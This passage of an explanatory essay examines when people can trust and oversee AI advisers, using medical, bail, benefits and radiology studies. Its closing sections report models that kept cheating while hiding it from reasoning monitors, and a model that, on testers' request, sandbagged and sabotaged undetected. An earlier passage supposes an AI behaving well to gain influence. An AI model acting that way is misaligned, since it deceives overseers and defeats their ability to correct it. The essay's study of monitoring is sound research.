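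Another approach is to test whether a pattern learned from honest answers still works on dishonest ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when a question included the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it included the name Bob. They then used the Alice questions to find a pattern inside each model that marked true answers, and applied it to the Bob questions. On a ranking test, the best version recovered 89 percent of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to find the pattern.

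This is encouraging, because the models still contained information about the right answer when they gave the wrong one. But the researchers had created the mistakes themselves and knew the truth in every case. If a model had learned to give the answers people believe in a field where people are wrong, it might not store the truth in a form that is so easy to extract.

Detectors for deliberate deception have similar limits. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that theirs caught 95 to 99 percent of a model's deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of ordinary chat. They did not consider this a dependable defence. Later that year, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested several detectors on a wider range of lies. The detectors often failed when nothing in the conversation itself revealed the lie, as in the last row of the table.

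A detector also needs a track record, and researchers can build one only from cases where they can establish the truth. They can make those cases harder and more varied. Having a second system argue against the first, as in debate, may also uncover some faked footage. So far, no one has shown that any method can tell the two kinds of reporter apart when nobody knows the answer.

### Keeping reliance within the limits of the record

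People who trust proven records can accept nearly all of this and reply that testing exposed the failures. Researchers found the flaw in Epic's model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients, and found KataGo's blind spots by playing against it. On this view, a misleading record is a reason to collect a better one. London already wants hospitals to use each system only for the task it was tested on, and to keep auditing it. People who hold this view could also demand more evidence as the stakes rise.

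A hospital can test the sepsis model on its own patients before doctors see any alerts, compare the scores with outcomes, and choose its own alert threshold. It can repeat the test when its patients or record-keeping change. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes proposals to monitor such systems after release, as regulators monitor drugs, because a program can become less accurate over time even if nobody alters it.

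Local testing needs many patients, however. A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to measure, to within five percentage points, the share that the model catches. About 3 percent of visits in the 2026 validation involved sepsis, and at that rate a hospital would need more than 11,000 visits. Michigan's hospital had nearly three times that many in four months, but a small rural hospital might need years. It could use other hospitals' results, but they may not apply because the model's accuracy varies so much between hospitals.

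Testing a system also gets harder once doctors use it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers think this had little effect on their results, partly because sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived. Still, a hospital that tests its system only while doctors are acting on its alerts could overestimate the system's accuracy for years.

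If opponents might attack its AI system, a hospital or bank can pay people to attack it and judge the system by the worst result they find. The worst result is much more informative than an average, but it shows only what those attackers managed to do, and KataGo's history suggests that later attackers may do better.

The advice to increase reliance gradually is weakest when the AI may have aims of its own. Such an AI could easily gain influence over large matters by behaving well in small ones. Testers would have to combine its record of success with evidence about its internal workings, or with tests in which misbehaviour looked safe and advantageous to the AI.

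Some important decisions also have no smaller version to practise on. The blog post *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* gives an extreme example, an AI system that would have to become superhumanly powerful before it could start solving the philosophical problems its builders had left to it. The builders could not safely test its answers first, because they would already depend on the system by the time it produced any. By London's rule, nobody should rely on such a system, however well it had done at everything else.

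## What the person advised knows and values that the system does not

A good record shows how often a system is right across many cases, but the person deciding may also know something about the particular case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist's equation uses facts such as a professor's age, academic subject and introversion to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would still rely on that prediction.

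Meehl's book reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. He did not conclude that experts should overrule a formula whenever they feel they know better. A broken leg is an unusual reason to overrule one, because it is rare, easy for anyone to confirm, and almost decisive. Most of what clinicians know beyond the formula is weaker evidence, such as an impression from an interview, and the danger is that people treat it as if it were just as decisive. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas and found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

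### Whether the verdict already includes the finding

Private information is what the advisee knows about the case and nobody gave the system. Its effect on a verdict can be hard to work out even when the information is good. Suppose a system puts the chance that a patient has a certain disease at 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1. The doctor has noticed a finding that is four times as likely in people without the disease as in people with it. If the system did not use the finding, she should divide the odds by four:

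(4 / 1) × (1 / 4) = 1 / 1,

which is a probability of 50 percent. If the system did use it, the 80 percent already includes it, and dividing again would count it twice. Suppose also that treatment is worthwhile only if the probability is above 60 percent. She should then treat the patient if the system used the finding and not if it didn't, and the verdict does not reveal which is true.

She may have to guess. If *w* is the probability, in her view, that the system used the finding, the chance of disease is

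0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.3*w*,

and this is above 60 percent only if *w* is more than one third.

The system may also have used something that overlaps with the finding, such as a related blood test. The doctor needs to know how much the finding matters *among patients with the same score*. A hospital can measure this without understanding the system, by counting how many past patients with the finding and a score of about 80 percent turned out to have the disease. If about 80 percent did, the score already reflects the finding, and if only half did, doctors should adjust for it. A few dozen patients would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases, provided the finding was recorded. Broken legs are too rare to count this way, but their effect is obvious without a count.

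Rohan Alur and colleagues have turned a similar idea into a general test of whether human judgement adds information. They look at patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart and check whether doctors' opinions still predict which are ill. In 2023 they applied a test of this kind to emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The doctors' decisions about whom to admit contained information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate. In a study of chest X-rays the following year, human judgement could improve on the algorithm for nearly 30 percent of patients, and the researchers could identify this group in advance.

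### Radiologists who had a better adviser

A doctor may have useful information and still be unable to combine it with an AI system's verdict. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists always saw a patient's chest X-ray. The researchers also showed them, at random, an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

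The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. No test is definitive for most chest conditions, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. The AI scored 85 percent on the ranking test used for the ECG network and outscored 78 percent of the radiologists tested. Most of them would have come closer to the standard by copying the AI.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, though it moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by about 4 percent. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' own estimates with the AI's scored 88 percent, so using both could improve accuracy.

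The average concealed effects that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average, in any such group of cases, for having more information. Agarwal and colleagues traced the harm to two errors. The first concerns weight, and they described it with the formula

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds),

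where "AI evidence" is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' behaviour fitted *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and separate evidence from the AI should multiply them by 16. She ought to end up at 80 percent. With these weights she ends up at about 38.

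The second error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose she sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 50 percent, and the AI's prediction is 30 percent. If only a few patients in a hundred have the disease, 30 percent is well above the average risk, and an independent prediction that high would be a reason to raise her estimate. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, so it is probably a reason to lower her estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists tended to raise their estimates, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers calculate that ignoring the overlap in evidence would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of cases.

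The researchers had told the participants that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them fifty examples of its output, so the participants knew which information it lacked. The result therefore weakens the hope that publishing a list of what each system uses would be enough to let doctors combine its verdicts with their own knowledge.

The experiment has limits. The five experts who set the standard had seen the history but not the AI's predictions, which may have made the history look more useful and the AI less so. The main results held up under several other standards, though some also relied on radiologists' opinions. The AI dates from 2019, and the participants did not work with it long enough to learn from its mistakes.

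If people cannot combine an AI's prediction with their own information well, a hospital might do better to keep the two apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases it should give to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost all cases. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in about half, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. Radiologists who reasoned ideally would work with the AI far more often, so the case for separation depends on how people now use the predictions, and training might weaken it.

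People seem to underweight AI advice outside this experiment too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, reports the same tendency in earlier research. But doctors can come to accept more of an AI's findings as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month almost doubled, with no change in patients' mortality.

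The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning its findings. The rate of agreement does not show which happened, and mortality is too crude a measure to settle it. Some radiologists also rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they cannot all have been making good use of what they knew.

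### Pooling knowledge by exchanging predictions

A doctor often cannot enter what she knows into a system, which may have no box for the way a patient winced when she pressed his abdomen. Some mathematical work suggests that she may not need one, because two parties can pool much of their information by exchanging only their predictions.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot "agree to disagree". If each one's probability for an event is common knowledge between them, the probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that such reasoners can get close to agreement by exchanging a limited number of messages, and that the limit does not depend on how much evidence they hold. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Collina, Goel and colleagues proved a similar result for parties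 who are far from ideal, such as a doctor and a neural network.

This could help the doctor who received the 80 percent verdict. She thinks it equally likely that the system did or did not use her finding, so she replies "65 percent". If she gives this reply only when she has seen such a finding, a system that learns from past exchanges can answer with the share of patients who turned out to have the disease when it said 80 and she said 65. That share is about 80 percent if the system's first figure already reflected the finding, and about 50 percent if it did not. She can therefore tell from the second answer whether the system had used the finding, even though neither side mentioned it.

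The result depends on a condition called *conversation calibration*. Among all the cases in which the doctor says 30 percent and the system replies 60 percent, for instance, 60 percent must turn out to have the disease. The doctor's replies to the system must be accurate in the same sense. This makes every change of mind an improvement. In that group of cases, the average squared error of the doctor's figure is

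0.6 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.33,

and the average squared error of the system's is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

The error has fallen by 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 by which they differed. In general, if they still differ by at least ε in a share δ of all cases, another round reduces the average error by at least ε²δ. The error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen at most

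1 / (ε²δ)

times. For the two to come within 10 percentage points in 90 percent of cases, the limit is 1,000 rounds. No doctor would exchange 1,000 messages about a patient, but this is the worst possible case, and a conversation that goes on for many rounds has also reduced the error many times.

Two parties can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose a drug is dangerous for patients who have exactly one of two gene variants, and safe for those who have both or neither. Half of all patients carry each variant, independently of the other. The doctor knows whether the patient has the first variant, and the system knows whether the patient has the second. Each puts the danger at 50 percent, so they agree immediately and stop, although together they could have known the answer for certain. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract version of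 this case and gives a condition that rules it out. Whenever the combined facts would allow a better prediction than a constant guess, one party's facts alone must also allow a prediction slightly better than a constant guess. If that holds, the final predictions are at least as accurate as the best rule of a chosen type that uses both parties' facts, such as a weighted sum of them.

Many medical findings probably meet this condition, since a symptom that matters in combination with others usually has some value by itself. The other requirements are harder to meet. The system has to revise its figure in response to the doctor, which an ordinary risk score never does. Both parties have to learn the outcome of each case. The doctor's replies also have to be calibrated, but the radiologists in the experiment made systematic mistakes as soon as they saw a prediction. The proofs show what doctors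 could achieve with a well-designed system and enough practice, but they may not achieve it now.

Collina, Goel and colleagues also show that the parties still agree within 1 / (εδ) rounds if they exchange only recommended *actions*, such as "treat" and "wait". This is closer to the way doctors talk. But the result holds only if the system uses the doctor's valuation of each possible outcome. If it weighs a missed disease differently than she does, she cannot tell whether "treat" reflects different evidence or different priorities.

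### What "operate" takes for granted

Advice to operate combines an estimate of what will happen with a judgement about what matters and how much risk is acceptable. Rosalind McDougall criticised this combination in 2019, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. She argued that such a ranking contains values, such as putting a longer life first, and that a patient might care more about avoiding suffering. She wanted developers to build systems that could take each patient's values into account. Ezio Di Nucci replied that she had confused advice with decisions, since a patient can hear a program's advice and still choose for herself. That is true, but if the advice is only "operate", the patient can't replace the program's priorities with her own.

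Suppose a patient has a painful back. Surgery would relieve the pain in 80 percent of cases like hers and damage a nerve in the other 20 percent. She is a violinist, and for her the damage would be ten times as bad as the relief would be good.

| | Surgery succeeds (80%) | Surgery damages a nerve (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | +1 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Do not operate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Surgery turns out better in four cases out of five, but it is still the wrong choice for her. She considers the damage ten times as bad as the relief is good, so the average value of surgery is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. For someone who considered the damage only twice as bad, the average would be +0.4, and that patient should have the operation. If developers trained a system to recommend whatever most often turned out best for similar patients, it would recommend surgery to both. Its success rate would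 be 80 percent, and further testing by that measure would not show that the advice was wrong for the first patient.

The treatment threshold in the earlier example contains a similar judgement. It makes sense to treat if the odds of disease exceed

(harm of treating a healthy person) / (harm of not treating an ill one).

A threshold of 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, implies that unnecessary treatment is one and a half times as bad as missing the disease. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the decisions in their experiment that the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition, which gives a threshold of one third. A doctor with those priorities would treat the patient whether the probability of disease was 50 or 80 percent, so she would not need to know whether the system had used her finding. Deciding first how bad each error is can therefore save effort.

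If the system gave the chance of each important outcome with and without surgery, the violinist could apply her own priorities. Somebody would still have to choose which outcomes to list, and anyone who included pain and survival but left out the use of her fingers would have made much of the decision for her. For patients who prefer a recommendation to a page of numbers, a doctor who knows them can make one, or the system can prompt them for their priorities before it recommends anything.

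### Outcomes that people cannot grasp

All this assumes that people can say how good or bad an outcome would be for them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that they always could if AI became vastly more intelligent than they are. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines the memoirs of humans whose purpose is to serve ants in whatever way the ants would want.

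In one memoir, the humans may only give information. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, though this doesn't always help. They can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus infects them. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse.

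In a later memoir, the humans may do anything the ants would want if they understood it. A council studies the ants' behaviour and decides they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop more quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want here, because an ant that could understand the offer would be a very different creature. If the council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be using its own idea of what is good for them.

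These memoirs describe two different problems. The ants could not have understood an antifungal, but they already cared about its result, a living colony. People are often in this position. A patient may know nothing about how chemotherapy works and still have a clear view about three more years of life with severe side effects. The journey at near light speed is the only outcome that the ants cannot assess. People face milder examples, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. Someone deaf from birth cannot fully know what hearing would be like before she decides about an implant, though she can talk to people who have had one.

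Nobody could do that for an outcome beyond all human understanding. Conitzer accepts that AI might never get that far ahead, and that people could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with effort and help. He doubts this, noting that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. The worry is remote for medical advice. It matters more for proposals to let AI systems decide how to use the resources of space, since people may have no words for some of the possible results.

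### Lange's rule for when to defer

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange tries to state when people should follow an AI system that is more reliable than they are. Lange starts from *preemptionism*, the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities. The argument is that if the authority is more reliable, mixing in one's own opinion can only lower the chance of being right.

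That argument fails if the person has evidence that the authority lacks, as the broken leg shows. Lange therefore treats a system's verdict as one reason among others, though usually a strong one. His rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
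3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He hopes the rule will also help experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. He thinks few current systems are reliable and well monitored enough to justify this kind of deference.

The person advised can often check the first three conditions, at least with help. A hospital can look up the patients on whom a company tested its system, although the sepsis model's results varied so much between hospitals that "the same area" may have to mean the same hospital. An institution can keep records that provide evidence of errors, even if a single doctor cannot. A second opinion is easy to recognise, but two systems that learned from the same data may share a mistake, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

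The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Lange worries that users will be so impressed by a system's success that they assume it has already taken their reasons into account. But users can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a system's output doesn't reflect a fact because that fact wasn't among its inputs. The system may have inferred it from other information. For example, an eye doctor who knew that a network had received only a photograph of the retina might adjust its estimate because the patient is a man. But networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's, so the estimate may already reflect his sex.

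Users can sometimes find out by experiment. Lange suggests giving the system the additional reason and asking for a new assessment. This works well with a risk calculator that has a field for the finding. A chatbot, however, may change its answer just because the user seems to want it to. To guard against this, the doctor could mention an irrelevant fact in the same tone. If the answer changes just as much, she has learned nothing about her finding. If the system is a fixed network that reads only images, the hospital would instead have to compare past patients with the same score, as described earlier.

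Lange's wording also makes the condition too easy to satisfy. A doctor nearly always knows something that an opaque system plausibly did not take into account, so she could reconsider almost every verdict. His rule gives no guidance on how far she should then depart from the verdict. The radiologists who had the clinical history clearly met the fourth condition, since they knew that the AI had not been given it, yet the AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Overriding the system helps only if the doctor is usually right when she does it, and a plausible gap in the system's information does not show that she will be.

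A stricter version would follow Meehl and make an exception only for a fact that the system almost certainly could not have known or inferred, and that is strong enough to change the decision. For a weaker fact, the doctor can work out the answer twice, first assuming that the system used the fact and then assuming that it did not. If both answers lead to the same treatment, she can stop there. If they lead to different treatments, as when the answers are 80 and 50 percent and the threshold is 60, the fact is a good reason to order another test when one is available and the patient can wait.

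Lange's rule also concerns only what to believe. Even if none of the four conditions applies, the violinist can accept that surgery has an 80 percent chance of success and still refuse it.

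## What a human overseer can do without the reasons

Besides users who know when to follow a system, institutions often want somebody to oversee it and catch its mistakes before they do harm. This oversight can be *case-level*, where a person reviews each verdict and can overturn it, or *system-level*, where people test, monitor and limit the system as a whole.

Suppose a benefits office requires an official to approve or refuse each verdict of a system whose reasons she cannot see. If she always approves, the office would make the same decisions without her. If she sometimes refuses on a hunch, she will make the office's decisions less accurate, like the doctor who overrode a system at random. The more accurate the system is, the better she has to be at telling its wrong verdicts from its right ones for her refusals to improve the decisions.

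Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong verdicts that she reverses, and *b* the share of correct ones that she reverses. If each verdict is a yes or a no, her review changes the share of correct decisions by

*ea* − (1 − *e*)*b*.

Suppose an official reverses 80 percent of the system's wrong verdicts and only 2 percent of its correct ones. She raises accuracy by about six percentage points if the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, but lowers it by more than one point if the system is wrong in 1 percent. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An office that considers a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful payment could still have good reason to let her review the refusals.

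She would probably also catch a smaller share of the mistakes if the system made fewer of them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes research by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka on this problem. People come to trust an accurate system, and the more they trust it, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

### How well people review verdicts

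In a 1999 experiment, Skitka and colleagues had students monitor the gauges of a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to events that needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, while students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although other instruments contradicted it.

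Professionals make similar mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A good AI system would make fewer mistakes, so the study is better evidence of what happens when advice is wrong than of how often patients would suffer.

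People who override a system often choose the wrong cases. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the largely random assignment of cases to judges. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better, and seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

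Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding the AI tended to help when the people were more accurate, but adding people tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was more accurate. Institutions that adopt a system because it outperforms their staff are usually in the latter situation.

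### Green's case against relying on human review

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies government use of algorithms, thinks governments have adopted human oversight without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

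An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by hiring somebody to sign them. Giving officials discretion does not help much if they use it badly, and Green cites evidence that they do. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as the matches were. The policies that require meaningful human involvement do not define it. They suggest explaining the system to officials and warning them not to rely on it too much, but in experiments explanations have mostly not helped, and people still rely too much on automation after training.

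Green also objects that human oversight makes flawed systems look safe and can shift the blame for their mistakes onto junior staff. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's COMPAS score at sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court did not trust the score enough to let it change any, judges had no reason to use it.

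The evidence supports Green's claim that agencies should not assume that review works, but it does not show that review always fails. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault produced some wrong risk scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff could see other information about each family, so they had grounds for doubting a score even if they did not know how the system produced it. The best bail judges also seem to have had such grounds.

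Green also argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That is plausible when the prediction is the chance that someone will commit a crime, but it is not true of all AI advice, because a reviewer can often check an answer she could not have found herself.

### Explanations a reviewer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this difference to explain why explanations so often fail to help. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose a system's answer is that there is a way through a maze. If the system also draws the path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced the system would not help them check, even if the list were completely faithful.

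Fok and Weld list earlier studies covering 29 pairings of a task with a type of explanation. In 24 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did not do better than both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without the explanation. In all five cases where people could verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than both.

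Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Four of the five successes also came from question-answering tasks, where the relevant facts often settle the answer. Still, the theory accounts for the common and confusing result that explanations raise people's accuracy but leave it below the AI's. If the AI is more accurate than the people, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their scores, even if they become worse at noticing its mistakes.

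Some answers are easier to verify than others. An overseer can confirm that a maze has a solution by tracing one valid path, but a failed path doesn't show that the maze has no solution. Similarly, a system that reports a broken bone can mark the break on the X-ray, but no mark could prove that every bone is intact.

If the system stops a woman's benefit because of undeclared income, the official at the benefits office can ask for the payslip. If it belongs to someone else with the same name, the official has found the mistake without needing to understand the system. If the system stops the benefit because the woman resembles people who committed fraud in the past, the official has nothing comparable to check, and the official's signature adds little protection.

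### Whether experienced users can rely on intuition

Nathan Gabriel Wood and Andrew Rebera are more hopeful about people who have nothing to check. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that a skilled operator can get to know an opaque system much as a handler gets to know an animal, learning what it does well and noticing signs that it is close to its limits. People can also respond to things nobody thought to include in the system. For example, software might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, but a human might hesitate because the soldier is bathing.

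Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. By default, they would not deploy an opaque system. A commander should consider one only if she would otherwise face more decisions than she could make well, and simpler systems and other people cannot help. She might then let it act only against incoming missiles and drones, and make the other decisions herself.

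The idea that a person's capacity for careful judgment is limited is useful for planning oversight. An official who has 400 verdicts to approve in a day will not examine the last one as carefully as the first. But under the rule, the commander would turn to the opaque system when she is busiest and therefore least able to supervise it, so she would need to set its limits before the crisis.

Familiarity with a system does not guarantee good intuition about it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where situations follow regular patterns and people have had a chance to learn them. A radiologist who sees the biopsy results a week later might learn when to doubt a system, but a commander who seldom finds out whether a system identified a target correctly probably will not. Wood and Rebera note that developers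 may retrain a system within weeks, and an operator's feel for the old version could then mislead her about the new one.

Wood and Rebera support their view with argument and examples, not experiments. An institution could test it by having operators write down which verdicts they distrust before anyone knows the outcome. If those verdicts turn out wrong more often than the others, the operators' intuition is useful even if they cannot explain it.

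### Overseeing the system as a whole

People can oversee a system as a whole without being able to recognise a wrong verdict when it appears. Testing before use detects common mistakes, and can show that a system does worse for some groups if the testers think to compare them. It misses disasters too rare to appear in the sample and problems that arise only once conditions change.

Green wants agencies to test the system together with human overseers, first ordinary volunteers and then professionals. Testers could include verdicts they know to be wrong and count how many the overseers reverse. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. Green would also require agencies to publish their justification for using an algorithm and to adopt it only after public review and approval. That would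 let people object to a system's purpose, which accuracy tests do not address.

Once a system is in use, monitoring can reveal that it has become less accurate. This works only if people eventually learn the right answer, and the system's own decisions can prevent that. If a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its system would reject, and accept any losses in exchange for the information. A court could not reasonably release dangerous defendants at random for the same purpose. Monitoring also reveals a problem only after it has affected somebody.

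The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organisations record overrides and look for patterns in them. A cluster of overrides might reveal a fault in the system. The records could also show which reviewers are usually right, and the study of bail judges suggests that reviewers can differ a lot in accuracy. An agency might then let the few reviewers with a good record override the system themselves, while the rest could only refer a case to a colleague.

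Some systems can also abstain when a case looks unfamiliar or their confidence is low. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, 70 of them among the 200 cases in which it is least confident. If it passes those 200 to people, its error rate on the rest falls from 10 percent to less than 4 percent. The overall result improves only if people get more of the 200 right than the system's 130, or 65 percent, and these cases may be hard for people too.

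Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed a rule that uses a system's confidence and doctors' past results to choose which cases to refer to a doctor. On past British mammograms, it produced 25 percent fewer false alarms than the usual readings by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. But referring uncertain cases does not catch a mistake that a system makes confidently. The pneumonia network was trained on many patients with asthma, so a new patient with asthma would not have been unusual compared with its training data.

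Comparing independently built systems can catch some confident mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong in 1 percent of cases and agree in 82 percent, so when they agree they are right almost 99 percent of the time. But if they are both wrong in 8 percent of cases, they agree in 96 percent and are right in about 92 percent of those, which is only slightly better than the 90 percent that one system gets right alone.

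Systems developed separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with language models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A hospital that compares two systems should measure how often they make the same mistake before it trusts their agreement.

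An institution can also limit what a system may do without having to detect its mistakes. A pharmacy can cap the dose its software may recommend, and a bank can cap the size of the loans its system approves alone. Such limits prevent a single large loss, but small losses can still add up. A system that underpays 50,000 people by £40 a month costs them £2 million a month in total.

Choosing reversible actions gives the other measures time to work. A doctor can start antibiotics while she waits for a blood test, then stop them if the test finds no infection. But reversing a decision may not undo its effects. The woman who lost her housing benefit could win her appeal after losing her home, and repaying the money would not get the home back. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as it would to the miners if the rescuers delayed until the water arrived. Institutions therefore have to compare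 the possible mistakes of acting and of waiting, and should not assume that doing nothing is safest.

### Reading a model's reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can monitor this text, usually with a second AI model because there is too much for people to read. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

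A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it will alter a test so that its faulty program passes, the overseer has caught it. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, since models often omit what influenced them. The method is also fragile. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that when they trained a model to avoid writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

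OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, reports that this kind of monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its reasoning text better and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

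Astra did these things because testers asked it to, and OpenAI says it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But monitors that rely on a model's text may raise fewer flags when that text reveals less, even if the model behaves no better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

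The text may become less informative in future models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's reported use of looped transformers. This design passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

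### Legal tests in Europe and the United States

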